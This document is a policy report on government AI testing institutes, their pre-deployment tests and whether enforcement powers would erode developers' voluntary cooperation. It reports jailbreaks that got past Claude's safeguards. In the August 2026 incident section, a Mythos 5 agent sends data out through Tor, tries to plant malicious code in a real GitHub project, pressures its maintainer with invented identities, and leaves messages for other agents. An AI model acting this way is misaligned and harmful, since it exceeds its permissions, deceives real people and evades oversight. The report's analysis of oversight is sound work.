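# Would enforcement powers end AI developers' voluntary cooperation with government AI institutes?

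## What the institutes do, and what cooperation and enforcement mean

AI institutes are government bodies that test advanced AI models and advise on their risks. The two leading institutes are Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Both test models from frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose systems, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They do some of this testing before the models are released to the public. Neither institute can order a developer to hand over a model, so developers take part voluntarily. Much of the debate over giving governments stronger powers is about how those powers would affect this voluntary cooperation.

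### Two institutes without powers

Both institutes date from November 2023. The British government had announced a Foundation Model Taskforce that April, renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce in September, and turned it into the AI Safety Institute around the time of its AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. The United States announced its own AI Safety Institute the same month. Araujo, Fort and Guest (2024), in *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes*, credit the design to Britain. By their count, the British institute had about £100 million to last until 2030 and dozens of researchers, while the American one had $10 million for 2024–25 and around a dozen staff.

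The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) describes the institute's mission as to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI. The government set it up because the companies that made the most advanced models did most of the testing themselves, and nobody outside could verify the results. Tests that bear on national security also require secret knowledge that only governments hold. The institute's three jobs were to test advanced systems, do basic research on safety, and pass information between companies, governments and researchers on a voluntary basis. It would not regulate, declare any system safe, or take responsibility for release decisions.

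Araujo and colleagues found that the American and Japanese institutes also lacked regulatory powers. They thought this had helped the institutes by sparing them the bureaucracy that comes with such powers and the political trouble of regulating an important industry.

The British institute became the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025 and still had no legal powers over developers. Labour's 2024 manifesto had promised "binding regulation" of the leading AI companies, but the government had not introduced it by October 2026, as Rough (2026) notes in *AI safety*, a House of Commons Library briefing. The Crime and Policing Act 2026 gave ministers a power to make regulations on AI safety, particularly against harms from illegal AI-generated content, but they had not used it.

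The American institute is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, in the Commerce Department. It was renamed CAISI in 2025 and, by October 2026, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI (FedScoop, *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, 2026). The newest name fits an order President Trump signed on 29 September, which replaces the term "artificial intelligence" in federal use (White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026). The institute has had three names in three years, and this report calls it CAISI. It is still tiny. In November 2026 it had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (ABC News, 2026).

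### How a pre-deployment test runs

The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) describes the procedure in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, which it wrote after about a year of testing. It starts when a developer offers an unreleased model. UK AISI is mainly interested in models likely to match or beat the best existing ones, and it uses the amount of training computation as a rough sign of which those will be.

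The two sides then settle terms. The institute wants guarantees that the developer will not log its test questions. One reason to keep the questions secret is that models "overfit" to widely circulated tests, an executive at Scale AI told FedScoop, so their scores stop meaning much. The developer wants its trade secrets protected. UK AISI uses code names for each main company and each exercise, and lets only named groups of staff see sensitive material. The American institute signed testing agreements with developers in 2024. In August 2026 the White House finalised a wider voluntary framework but has not released the text, according to the CBS News article *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Outsiders therefore cannot check what terms the framework sets for American tests.

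UK AISI does much of its work before the model arrives. It designs and reviews its experiments, and even drafts the report, because the launch date may be close. The testers also ask for more than the public product. They want a "helpful-only" version, which hasn't had the training that teaches a model to refuse harmful requests. They also want to be able to switch the other safeguards on and off, and to fine-tune the model, which means training it further on particular tasks. This helps them find the limit of what the model can do, since a determined outsider may eventually reach it.

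Testing comes in three tiers. Tier 1 is automated and includes sets of questions on subjects such as chemistry, which another AI model marks against experts' grading schemes, and tasks in which the model must break into a target computer and find a hidden "flag". The runs take a few days, or one to two weeks with checking and writing up. Worrying results lead to Tier 2, in which people spend one to two weeks testing the model by hand and devising new attacks on its safeguards. Tier 3 is for large jumps in ability and can take several weeks. It involves full teams of specialists and sometimes trials that compare how well people do a task with the model and with existing tools such as internet search. The AI Security Institute called these tiers a work in progress and an ideal end state, so some tests may well have fallen short of them.

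The testers aim to report back to the developer before release. A report may describe a specific attack that got past the safeguards, which the developer can then block. The developer alone decides whether to fix the fault, delay the launch, or release the model as it stands. UK AISI judged the science too immature for a test to certify that a model is safe.

### What cooperation consists of

Developers contribute three things to such a test, and a new law would not necessarily affect all three in the same way.

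One is early access, which means use of the model before release, with enough time to test it. If an institute receives a model ten days before launch, it can put the model through Tier 1 and little else, even if the developer can truthfully say that the government saw it before release.

Another is candour, a developer's willingness to tell the institute unfavourable or sensitive things it doesn't have to disclose. UK AISI asks for regular technical discussions with the staff who know the model best, covering the model's abilities, how to elicit them, and the results of the company's own tests. Much of the value of a short test probably comes from these discussions. An engineer who mentions that the model behaved oddly with a certain tool may save the testers a week of work, and no contract could have specified that remark in advance.

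Cooperation also includes a developer's willingness to fix a safeguard, withhold a feature or delay a release because of what testers find.

In *Guardrails for growth* (2026), the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee found nearly the same three weaknesses in the British arrangements. It concluded that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access to models before release, disclosure of incidents, or action when the public assessment of a model differs from the company's.

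A new law could easily affect access, candour and action on findings differently. A statute can require developers to deliver a model by a set date. Requiring an engineer's candid remark is much harder, because an official has to know about something before demanding it. A power to block releases would, almost by definition, make developers act on findings, but it would also give them a reason to keep the worst findings to themselves. So a law might well bring earlier access and less candour at once, which people will miss if they ask only whether "cooperation" would fall.

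### Kinds of power, from weakest to strongest

A duty to report is the mildest enforcement power. President Biden's executive order on AI of October 2023 required developers to notify the government about models trained with more than 10²⁶ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for government approval of frontier models, notes that no model at the time had crossed that threshold. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

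An access power goes further by letting officials demand the model, or information about it, but it does not let them stop the model's release. The US Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938 gave the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) a similar power to inspect factories, alongside stronger powers. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee lists the lack of statutory access to models and the lack of a power to halt deployment as separate gaps in British law, and Parliament could fill either one without filling the other.

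A regulator with the power to fine can make a developer pay for refusing to cooperate. Under the European Union's AI Act, the European Commission can fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission's AI Office is unusual among the bodies that Araujo and colleagues surveyed because it both evaluates models, as the institutes do, and regulates the market.

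The strongest power is approval, under which a company may not sell a product, or in some cases even develop it, until a regulator agrees. The FDA approves drugs this way, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves aircraft designs. Approval powers vary considerably. The 1938 Act gave the FDA only 60 days to reject a drug; amendments in 1962 extended this to 180 days and required trials of whether the drug works as well as whether it is safe. *Certified Safe* also treats a power of recall as effectively a form of approval, since a regulator that can pull a product off the market the day after launch can control the launch. That seems right for models that customers use through the developer's servers. It is less convincing for open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, because a recall does not bring back copies that people have already downloaded.

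*Certified Safe* works out in detail what approval of a frontier model would involve, mostly on the pattern of the FAA's process for new aircraft and with an imaginary Federal AI Administration in charge. It covers only models whose developers plan to use more than 10²⁶ operations in training. The process has five phases, with a gate at the end of each that the regulator must open:

- Ideation: the developer talks informally with officials about the planned model and reports how much computation it will use.
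- Before training: the developer applies for permission to train. The application gives the design, the training data, a timetable, safety measures and security at the data centre. It must also predict how capable the model will be at set points during training, with margins of error. A board of officials and independent experts checks it.
- Training: the regulator draws up a list of requirements, the "certification basis", and the developer plans experiments to meet each one.
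- Compliance: the developer runs the experiments. If the regulator accepts the results, it issues a card with the conditions of legal release.
- After deployment: the developer keeps up the safety and security measures that the regulator has set.

This is a very different relationship from a few weeks of testing before launch. Officials would be involved before there was a model to test, so they would almost certainly have early access. *Certified Safe* gives reasons to expect that firms could become either more or less candid. It observes that developers in a largely unregulated industry are not very forthcoming about safety, and that a firm that needs a certificate has a motive to share data and earn the regulator's trust. But the regulator would depend on the firm's experimental results, and the firm might falsify them or hide unfavourable ones to get approval. The proposal relies on broad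 inspection powers to verify what firms submit.

### The question

The question is how much each enforcement power would reduce each part of cooperation, depending on which body holds that power. The power to require reports and the power to block a model's release are both enforcement powers, but an argument against one may not apply to the other.

It matters which body holds the enforcement powers, because testing and enforcement can be assigned to different bodies. Parliament could give an access power to a separate regulator and leave UK AISI as it is, or it could combine the two roles as the EU has done. Formal separation may also mean little in practice. CAISI has no powers over developers, but developers who speak frankly to it have to consider who else will hear what they say. In late 2026 its officials were asked to report informally to an office of the White House, according to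 PBS News (2026), in *AP sources*. A month earlier Reuters (2026), in *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, had relayed a report by the news site The Information that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials there.

Any change in cooperation should be measured against cooperation as it actually is. Developers already cooperate under some pressure. Araujo and colleagues suggest that the institutes probably found it easier to negotiate access because developers who refused faced the prospect of stronger enforcement. Cooperation has also been interrupted. In September 2026 the White House asked developers to withhold new models from UK AISI until American agencies had finished their own reviews, and access returned only after 17 days, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) recount in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*.

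The British government has stated a slightly different worry, that a law in Britain alone could restrict access to technology from overseas. Jonathan Reynolds, the Business Secretary, gave this reason for rejecting compulsory testing in December 2026, according to Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026). A developer that responded to such a law by keeping its products from British customers would be taking a heavier step than telling the testers less, and would lose sales.

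## The American testing agreements since 2024

On 29 August 2024 the American institute, then called the US AI Safety Institute (US AISI), announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. Each company would give it access to major new models before and after public release. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the institute and the companies would also jointly research how to measure a model's abilities and risks, and how to reduce those risks. The institute planned to suggest safety improvements to both companies, working closely with its British counterpart.

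Each agreement is a memorandum of understanding, which records what the parties intend to do and usually cannot be enforced in court. NIST announced no deadline for handing over a model and no penalty for failing to. It also did not say what counts as a "major" model, how long before release the testers would get one, whether they would get a version without safeguards, or what a company would do about a bad result. The memoranda may settle some of these points, but NIST withheld the texts because of "commercial sensitivities", according to Nextgov/FCW's *OpenAI, Anthropic to collab with NIST on AI safety testing*. This makes it very hard for outsiders to judge whether the companies have kept their word. They cannot tell, for example, whether a company that delivers a model three days before launch has broken its agreement.

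### The laws in the background

OpenAI and Anthropic signed their agreements while California's legislature was in the last days of voting on SB 1047, a safety bill for developers of the largest models. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Anthropic Agree to Work With US Institute on Safety* (2024) placed the agreements in the context of this growing push for regulation. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, welcomed his company's agreement on X and added that it was important for such testing to happen "at a national level". He was probably thinking of California. A developer that would rather deal with the federal government than with fifty state governments has a good reason to show that the voluntary federal arrangement works.

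Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 a month later, and both companies still let the institute test their models that autumn. So the California bill cannot have been the only reason for the agreements, although other laws remained possible.

One compulsory duty was already in force under President Biden's 2023 order. The order used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets the president direct private industry for national defence, to make developers share their safety test results with the government. This use of the act drew a good deal of criticism, as Brookings' *A technical AI government agency plays a vital role* (2025) recounts. The order's threshold was 10²⁶ operations, which SB 1047 would also have used at first. Scholefield, Martin and Barten note in *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) that the order let the Secretary of Commerce revise that figure.

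The duty and the agreements therefore coexisted for almost five months, until January 2025. The duty covered the results of a company's own tests, while the agreements gave government testers access to the model itself. A developer could have complied fully with the order without giving the institute access to any model.

Two of the leading developers signed voluntary agreements with an institute whose parent department had a role in a compulsory scheme. NIST presented the agreements as building on the order and on promises that developers had already made to the White House. This is some evidence against the broadest worry about enforcement, that any legal compulsion drives developers away.

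The evidence is weaker than it looks, however, because the threshold was so high that the duty may have had little effect. There seems to be no public account of which companies reported under the order, what they reported, or whether any refused, so it is unclear whether developers found the duty burdensome. The duty also gave officials no way to stop a release, so the episode offers very little evidence of how developers would respond to an approval power.

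The legal duty in President Biden's 2023 executive order disappeared when President Trump revoked the order, while the voluntary testing agreements survived. A legal duty is not always firmer than a promise, though people who favour enforcement powers often assume it is. One president can cancel another's order in a day, whereas only Congress can repeal a statute. The American experience of 2023–25 is therefore an argument for putting any duty into a statute, and perhaps a reason not to count the order as a real trial of compulsion.

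### The two joint tests of 2024

In late 2024, the American and British institutes jointly tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release on 22 October, and OpenAI's o1 before its release on 5 December. Each institute ran its own tests, and both shared their first findings with the developer before launch.

US AISI and UK AISI (2024) report "a limited period of access" to Claude without giving the number of days, and they use almost the same words about o1. Staff spent much of that period preparing. They first ran trial versions of the tests on a small set of tasks, checked the results by hand, and corrected prompts and test environments that might have held the model back. They then ran the full set and wrote up the results.

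In the American hacking test of o1, each model made ten attempts at each of 40 challenges, with up to 100 messages per attempt, or as many as 40,000 messages per model. After the full run, staff found faults in the o1 tests, fixed what they could and ran everything again. If a developer cuts a week from the testing period, the testers may well not have time for a second run.

#### Claude 3.5 Sonnet

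The Claude test covered biology, hacking, software development and the strength of the model's safeguards. The new model was slightly better than the best model the institutes compared it with in most areas, and slightly worse in a few. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* reports that Claude solved 32.5% of the 40 public hacking challenges in the American test, against 35% for the best comparison model. In the British test, it solved 36% of the tasks at "cybersecurity apprentice" level, against 29%. The American institute also had Claude try to improve other machine-learning models. On a scale where 100% is the best improvement humans had achieved, Claude averaged 57% and the best comparison model 48%.

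In biology, the American testers used multiple-choice questions drawn from practical research work. Claude did much worse than human experts on most of them when it worked alone, but with bioinformatics software it beat the experts on questions about DNA and protein sequences. UK AISI also tested biology but did not publish its findings.

Anthropic's worst results were on safeguards. The American testers tried publicly available "jailbreaks", inputs designed to make a model answer requests it should refuse, and the model answered in most cases. UK AISI also used some private jailbreaks and could routinely get past the safeguards. Both institutes noted that other companies' models had the same weakness and that developers have further ways to prevent misuse.

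Anthropic learned this before launch and released the model. NIST's summary mentions no change that Anthropic made in response. The public learned of the results on 19 November, four weeks after the release.

This case offers some support for the voluntary system. An institute without enforcement powers found an embarrassing weakness in a partner's product, published it, and went on working with the partner. The support is limited because earlier research had found the same weakness in rival models, so the news can't have done Anthropic much harm. It is much less clear whether a developer would accept as readily a finding that applied to it alone and could delay a launch.

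#### OpenAI's o1

The o1 test covered three areas but not safeguards. OpenAI had supplied an early version that lacked some of the safeguards planned for the public release, so trying to break the early version's safeguards would have revealed little about the public one. The early version also had trouble calling software tools and formatting its answers, so the testers rewrote their prompts and added simple ways for the model to recover from errors.

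The faults in the early version make the results hard to interpret. In the American test, o1 solved 45% of the hacking challenges at least once in ten attempts, and the best comparison model solved 35% (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024). In the British test, o1 only matched the best comparison model on apprentice-level tasks, at 46%. On easier tasks, which UK AISI rates as suitable for a technical non-expert, o1 solved 79% and the best comparison model solved 90%. o1 may really have been worse at these tasks, or the faults may have held it back. The institutes noted that a version better adapted to using tools might do better on many of the tests, and they made no claims about other versions.

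A developer can keep its promise of early access in good faith and still give testers a model from which they learn less than they would like. The earlier testers get a model, the less finished it is likely to be, so a law requiring access two months before launch would probably lead to more tests of unfinished models. A sensible rule might require access twice, once early and once to a near-final version.

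The o1 test also shows how widely the government could share a developer's information, even in 2024. OpenAI had made its agreement with an institute that sets standards, but specialists from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and an intelligence agency, the National Security Agency, read transcripts of the model's attempts and gave their opinions on what it could do in real operations.

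#### What the testers could not examine

The institutes tested both models in only a few areas and warned readers not to treat the results as a sign that either was safe to release. They expected users to find techniques that the testers had missed. They had also spent far less on running the models than it would cost to pay a person to do the same tasks, so the results may understate what a determined and well-funded user could achieve. They thought firmer conclusions would require more time, resources and ways of setting up the model as an agent, as well as monitoring after release.

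An access power could lengthen the testing period and guarantee access to the finished model, but it would not fund more tests or give testers a way to predict what millions of users will discover.

### From two companies to five

The agreements could easily have lapsed under the new administration. President Trump revoked the Biden order that had led to the institute's creation, then had officials review everything the government had done under it. The administration kept the institute but changed its purpose. In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it CAISI. According to Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025), it would pay more attention to the potential of commercial AI while still testing systems for safety and vulnerabilities.

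Lutnick had ruled out enforcement powers a week earlier. ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation* reports that he told an awards ceremony, "We're not going to regulate it," and promised to build on voluntary work instead. The centre's new duties included guarding American companies against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments, so the government had asked it to represent the interests of the industry it tested. That might make developers more comfortable about talking to the centre, but it might also make outsiders trust its findings less.

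On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. It had also renegotiated its two 2024 agreements to fit its instructions from Lutnick and the administration's AI Action Plan. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of leading models that the developers had not yet released. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* does not give separate totals for tests before and after release.

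Developers also gave the centre more access than before, frequently providing models with some or all of their safeguards removed. The new agreements allow testing in classified settings and let staff from across the government take part, many of them through a group of national security specialists called the TRAINS Taskforce. In 2024, specialists from two other agencies had read transcripts of the o1 test. By 2026, developers were accepting wider government involvement as a normal part of the agreements they signed.

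The government promised not to regulate, and over the following year access became wider and deeper. This is good evidence that cooperation can grow without enforcement powers, and the best the American agreements provide. But there are two reasons for caution.

The list of companies with agreements grew slowly. For 20 months after the first agreements, the institute announced none with Google DeepMind, one of the leading developers. It may have had informal access to Google's models in that time, but the public had no way of knowing. Because the system is voluntary, each company decides whether and when to take part.

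The threat of regulation also remained. According to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, reports had appeared a day before the announcement that the White House was considering stronger oversight, including clearance of new models before release. One day is too short to negotiate three agreements, so these reports did not produce them. But the companies may well have known what officials were discussing, and a voluntary agreement is an easy way to make a compulsory one look unnecessary. Developers may cooperate because the institute is harmless or in order to keep it harmless, and the events of May 2026 fit both views equally well.

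The renegotiation also exposes a weakness on the government's side, although discussions of voluntary access usually assume that the company is the party that might walk away. The administration reopened agreements that its predecessor had made, and a spokesperson confirmed to Axios only that they were "ongoing" and updated. Nobody outside knows what either side gained or gave up. The centre's leadership was also unsettled. Chris Fall had just become director after Collin Burns, a former Anthropic employee, was reportedly pushed out four days into the job. An engineer deciding how much to tell the centre might reasonably wonder who would be running it in six months.

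An executive order and export controls changed the policy setting again in June. In August, the White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing models' hacking abilities, weeks after AI agents had broken into companies' systems (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*).

### The bill to put the institute into law

CAISI has no statute of its own. A commerce secretary renamed and redirected it in 2025, and a later one could presumably close it. Members of Congress have been trying to give it a firmer basis since 2024, when the House Science Committee approved a bill to establish such a centre in law. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google endorsed the bill (House Science Committee, *H.R. 9497, AI Advancement and Reliability Act*, 2024), but Congress did not enact it.

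Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, tried again on 18 June 2026 with the *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), H.R. 9363, which had co-sponsors from both parties. The House Science Committee approved it 29 to 0 a week later.

The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026), the text put before the committee, would give the centre a basis in law. The director would set up a process for developers to enter into voluntary testing agreements. The tests could be classified, and would cover risks to national and economic security such as cyberattacks and biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. The text expressly withholds any "regulatory, rulemaking, or enforcement authority" from the centre, and a developer could legally refuse to take part.

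Its most interesting provision is a use restriction, a rule against using information given to a testing body to punish whoever provided it. No federal, state, local or tribal government could use what a developer tells the centre to regulate the developer's related activities. The centre could not publish the information without the developer's consent, and the public could not obtain it through a freedom of information request.

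This is a direct attempt to protect candour, and it would work even if Congress later gave enforcement powers to another agency. An engineer could tell the centre about a worrying result without giving a regulator the means to act on it. However, the protection covers information that a developer shares or provides, while the director may publish the centre's own evaluations. The text does not make clear whether the protection covers a dangerous ability that the testers themselves discover in a model the developer supplied, which is the kind of finding a developer would worry about most. A regulator could argue that this is the centre's finding and that the restriction does not apply. The developer would answer that the finding came from a model it had provided voluntarily.

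The restriction would be important because the bill would also spread the centre's findings around the government. The director would have to consult the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies, and could send assessments straight to the National Security Council in the White House. PBS News described the centre's reporting to a White House office in late 2026 as informal. The bill would provide a formal channel, with a legal limit on what officials could do with information from developers. But "regulate" is a narrower word than "disadvantage", so it is doubtful that the limit would stop an official from, for example, holding a developer's admission against it when awarding a contract.

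Congress could revisit the centre's powers later. The bill allows the Commerce Secretary to study whether the centre should move elsewhere in the department, and the study could include recommendations for "any additional authority". The section would also expire after five years. A developer might therefore see the bill as promising only temporary immunity, though that is still more than it has now.

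The main dispute in committee was over funding. The bill would authorise $20 million a year, twice the maximum Congress had allowed the centre for 2026. Obernolte called this "insufficient" and proposed $100 million, but withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew the right figure, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). He also withdrew a proposal to lift the bill's cap of 15 specially recruited technical experts. Five developers are under agreement and each releases several models a year, so a shortage of staff may limit the centre's testing more than a lack of access to models.

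A broader bipartisan bill would require developers to publish safety reports before deploying new frontier models, report accidents to CAISI, and undergo audits by private organisations that CAISI had licensed. A violation could bring a $1 million penalty, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Parts of the industry have objected to the audits and the demands for data. The penalty would be trivial for a company of OpenAI's size. The larger change would be to CAISI's role, since developers would have to report accidents to a centre they now talk to voluntarily.

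Neither approach had become law by the autumn. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that, by 17 September, none of the 11 AI bills that committees had approved over the summer had reached the House floor. Bills lapse when a Congress ends, so unless both chambers pass H.R. 9363 by early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

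## British access to unreleased models, 2023 to 2026

When the British institute began, most of the leading developers publicly promised it access to their unreleased models, but at least three were slow to provide it. Access then improved considerably, until the American government interrupted it in the autumn of 2026.

### From the Bletchley promise to the first tests

Developers first promised access before the institute existed. In June 2023 Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, announced that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind would give British researchers early access to new models, as Morrison reported in *Rishi Sunak touts UK AI safety research at London Tech Week*. At the Bletchley Park summit that November, a larger group of companies agreed that government agencies in ten countries and the EU would test next-generation models before and after deployment. Pinsent Masons' *AI safety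 risk testing regime agreed at safety summit* lists the companies as Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Google DeepMind, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI.

Even then, it was unclear whether the plan was voluntary or binding (UKTN, 2023). Sunak said that the companies at the summit had granted Britain "privileged access", and that the institute would be ready to assess the next generation of models before their deployment in 2024. On the same day the Labour Party, then in opposition, promised to make such tests compulsory if it won power. The developers therefore made their commitments while the main opposition party was proposing to turn them into law. OpenAI and Anthropic later signed their American agreements in similar circumstances, during the debate over SB 1047.

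According to the AI Safety Newsletter, Politico reported in 2024 that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had failed to share their models with UK AISI before deployment. Only London-based Google DeepMind had done so. Anthropic had released Claude 3, which the newsletter described as the most powerful model then open to the public, without giving the institute any time to test it. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told Politico that pre-deployment testing was "a nice idea but very difficult to implement".

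The institute's own account was slightly more positive. In the AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024), published that May, its chair wrote that the institute had tested one frontier model before deployment and had seen "real engagement" from the leading companies. The institute did not name the model or its developer. Google DeepMind seems most likely to have supplied it, in which case the two accounts agree. The institute had also run a larger exercise in April, but on models that were already public.

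Clark had a point about the difficulty. When the institute's chair arrived in government in June 2023, the responsible department employed one AI researcher, and by May 2024 the institute had just over 30. Fitting testing into a launch schedule can't have been easy with a team that small, still writing its first tests. But Google DeepMind evidently managed it with the same team, so the difficulty can't fully explain why the other three didn't.

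OpenAI and Anthropic had both agreed to pre-release testing by the autumn of 2024, when UK AISI and its American counterpart jointly tested o1 and the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Since the spring, Labour had won the general election on a manifesto that promised binding regulation, and both companies had signed agreements with the American institute. The American agreements may well have mattered more, because a company already preparing a model for American government testers could give the British access too with little extra work. If that is right, British access depended on American goodwill from early on, though this caused no visible trouble for almost two years.

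### Access at its best, in the first half of 2026

British ministers were reluctant to say which developers gave access. In January 2026 a parliamentary questioner noted that Google DeepMind had given the institute Gemini 3 before release, and asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had done the same with their latest models. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, replied on 14 January that the government "does not give a running commentary" on the models it was testing or had access to, citing commercial and security sensitivities, as Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records. He added that the institute aims to publish results where it can.

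The commercial reason is fair, since rivals could use a list of models under test to learn what a company was about to launch. It is less clear why the government could not name models after their release. Keeping the names secret also weakens the voluntary system, because skipping a test does little harm to a developer's reputation if nobody outside finds out.

The available evidence suggests that British access was good in the spring of 2026. In April, Anthropic announced Mythos but kept it from the public for fear that the model could find and exploit flaws in networks around the world. UK AISI was the only government organisation outside the United States to receive Mythos for safety testing, according to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). The institute published its findings six days after the announcement. One of its tests is a simulated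 32-step attack on a corporate network, which would take a skilled person about 20 hours. Mythos was the first model to complete it, succeeding in three of ten attempts, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*.

Developers also acted on what the testers told them. Xander Davies, who leads the institute's team of simulated attackers, told The New York Times that companies try to fix the faults his team finds and then report back. The team had recently taken about six hours to get hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest chatbot. By then the institute had found major safety gaps in every leading model it had tested, and developers kept sending models. Cooperation was thus fairly good on early access and acting on findings, but developers told the institute's researchers nothing about how they had trained and built their top models.

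Then, in June, Washington imposed temporary export restrictions on two new Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, the latter made for general use. Foreign users lost access to both. Koopman (2026) reported in *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban* that White House officials said there was "zero chance" of an exemption for Britain. The restrictions did not keep UK AISI from Mythos 5 for long, since it was testing the model by 25 July. But they showed that the American government could use the law to cut off British users' access, whatever Anthropic wanted.

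On 8 July Narayan gave more detail than in January. The minister told Parliament that the institute was receiving recent "core" frontier models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI before deployment, and did not rule out legislation in the longer run, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026). This is the clearest official statement of the British position before the autumn. It leaves out xAI and Meta, which the January question also covered. Because it refers only to "core" models, a company could also withhold a specialised or restricted model without contradicting it.

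### The institute's findings of August 2026

In early August UK AISI published findings that were awkward for two of these partners and for itself. Its *Incident Report* (2026) describes an exercise in which AI agents, models that work through a task on their own over many steps, had to break into a simulated network. The institute made 122 runs with seven models to compare a new network with an old one. It gave the agents access to the open internet and used its status as a trusted testing partner to switch off the developers' filters against hacking.

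On 28 July the institute's security staff noticed data leaving one of the test systems through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. An agent running on Mythos 5 had tried to slip malicious code into a real open-source project on GitHub, a site where programmers share and review code. It had researched the project's maintainers and used several invented identities to press one of them to approve the code. The maintainer refused. The agent had also posted public messages on GitHub for other agents working on the same task, and later agents found and used the accounts and files it had left behind. The institute ended all the runs within an hour of the alert, but the behaviour had begun three days earlier.

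The investigators counted 19 unsanctioned actions in ten of the runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two, both in one of its 35 runs. These rates are a poor guide to how often either model would behave this way elsewhere, because most of the actions were part of one long effort by one agent.

The institute accepted some of the blame. It had misconfigured some of the instructions, so agents wrongly believed the task had no legitimate solution. It also had not told the agents to leave real people alone, and nobody was monitoring the runs live. It found no resulting real-world harm but conceded that several cases had come close. It promised live monitoring and tighter control of internet access, and planned an outside review by the evaluation group METR. It said it was continuing to work closely with Anthropic and OpenAI on the investigation.

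This was a harder test of the voluntary system than the jailbreaks of 2024, because the institute had published new and alarming findings about two named products, and most of the findings concerned one company.

### Mythos 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra

Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September. Like the first Mythos, it went only to approved organisations, the members of an industry group called Project Glasswing. The Financial Times then reported that UK AISI had not received the model before launch, although comparable American organisations had. British officials told the paper they feared a wider protectionist shift among American AI companies.

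The Financial Times reported, according to The Next Web, that this was the first time a developer had withheld a major model from the institute before launch. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* calls it a first for Anthropic's models. Both descriptions conflict with Politico's 2024 report that Claude 3 was released without any British testing. A safer description is the first publicly known lapse since Anthropic began giving the institute pre-release access.

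The government avoided criticising Anthropic. A Cabinet Office spokesperson told ITPro that the institute was still collaborating closely with its partners, "including Anthropic", and that the week before it had tested GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's most powerful model, ahead of its public release. Any explanation of the episode has to account for OpenAI giving the institute an unreleased model at about the time Anthropic withheld one.

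### The White House request

On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from UK AISI until the American government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity. Politico's sources were a person familiar with the matter and a senior administration official, according to Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). A British official confirmed the story to Bloomberg the next day, according to Stan's *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (2026).

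The senior official said that the White House wanted to make sure American systems were secure before companies shared the models with partners. This makes some sense, because a model that is very good at finding flaws in software will find them in American software too, and a government may want to patch its own systems before anyone else runs the model. Stan reports that the official also gave a reason that had less to do with security, which was that the developers were American and the White House had followed the same policy "with every new frontier model".

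That last claim is hard to reconcile with the fact that the institute received Mythos in the spring and published its results within a week of the announcement. A weaker version may be true, in which the policy was only that American agencies go first. The British could then still test a model before release whenever the Americans finished in time. That may be what happened with GPT-6 Astra, although neither government has confirmed it.

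UK AISI's public response was mild. Its director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged that the institute lacked access to Anthropic's model. The institute had no legal right to invoke, and an institute that hopes to receive the next model has little to gain from a public quarrel with the company or the US government.

#### Was there a second withheld model?

Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, describes the September events as the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model. The supposed second model is Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic launched on 22 September, the same day OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Kelly took Politico's report to mean that the White House request covered these models.

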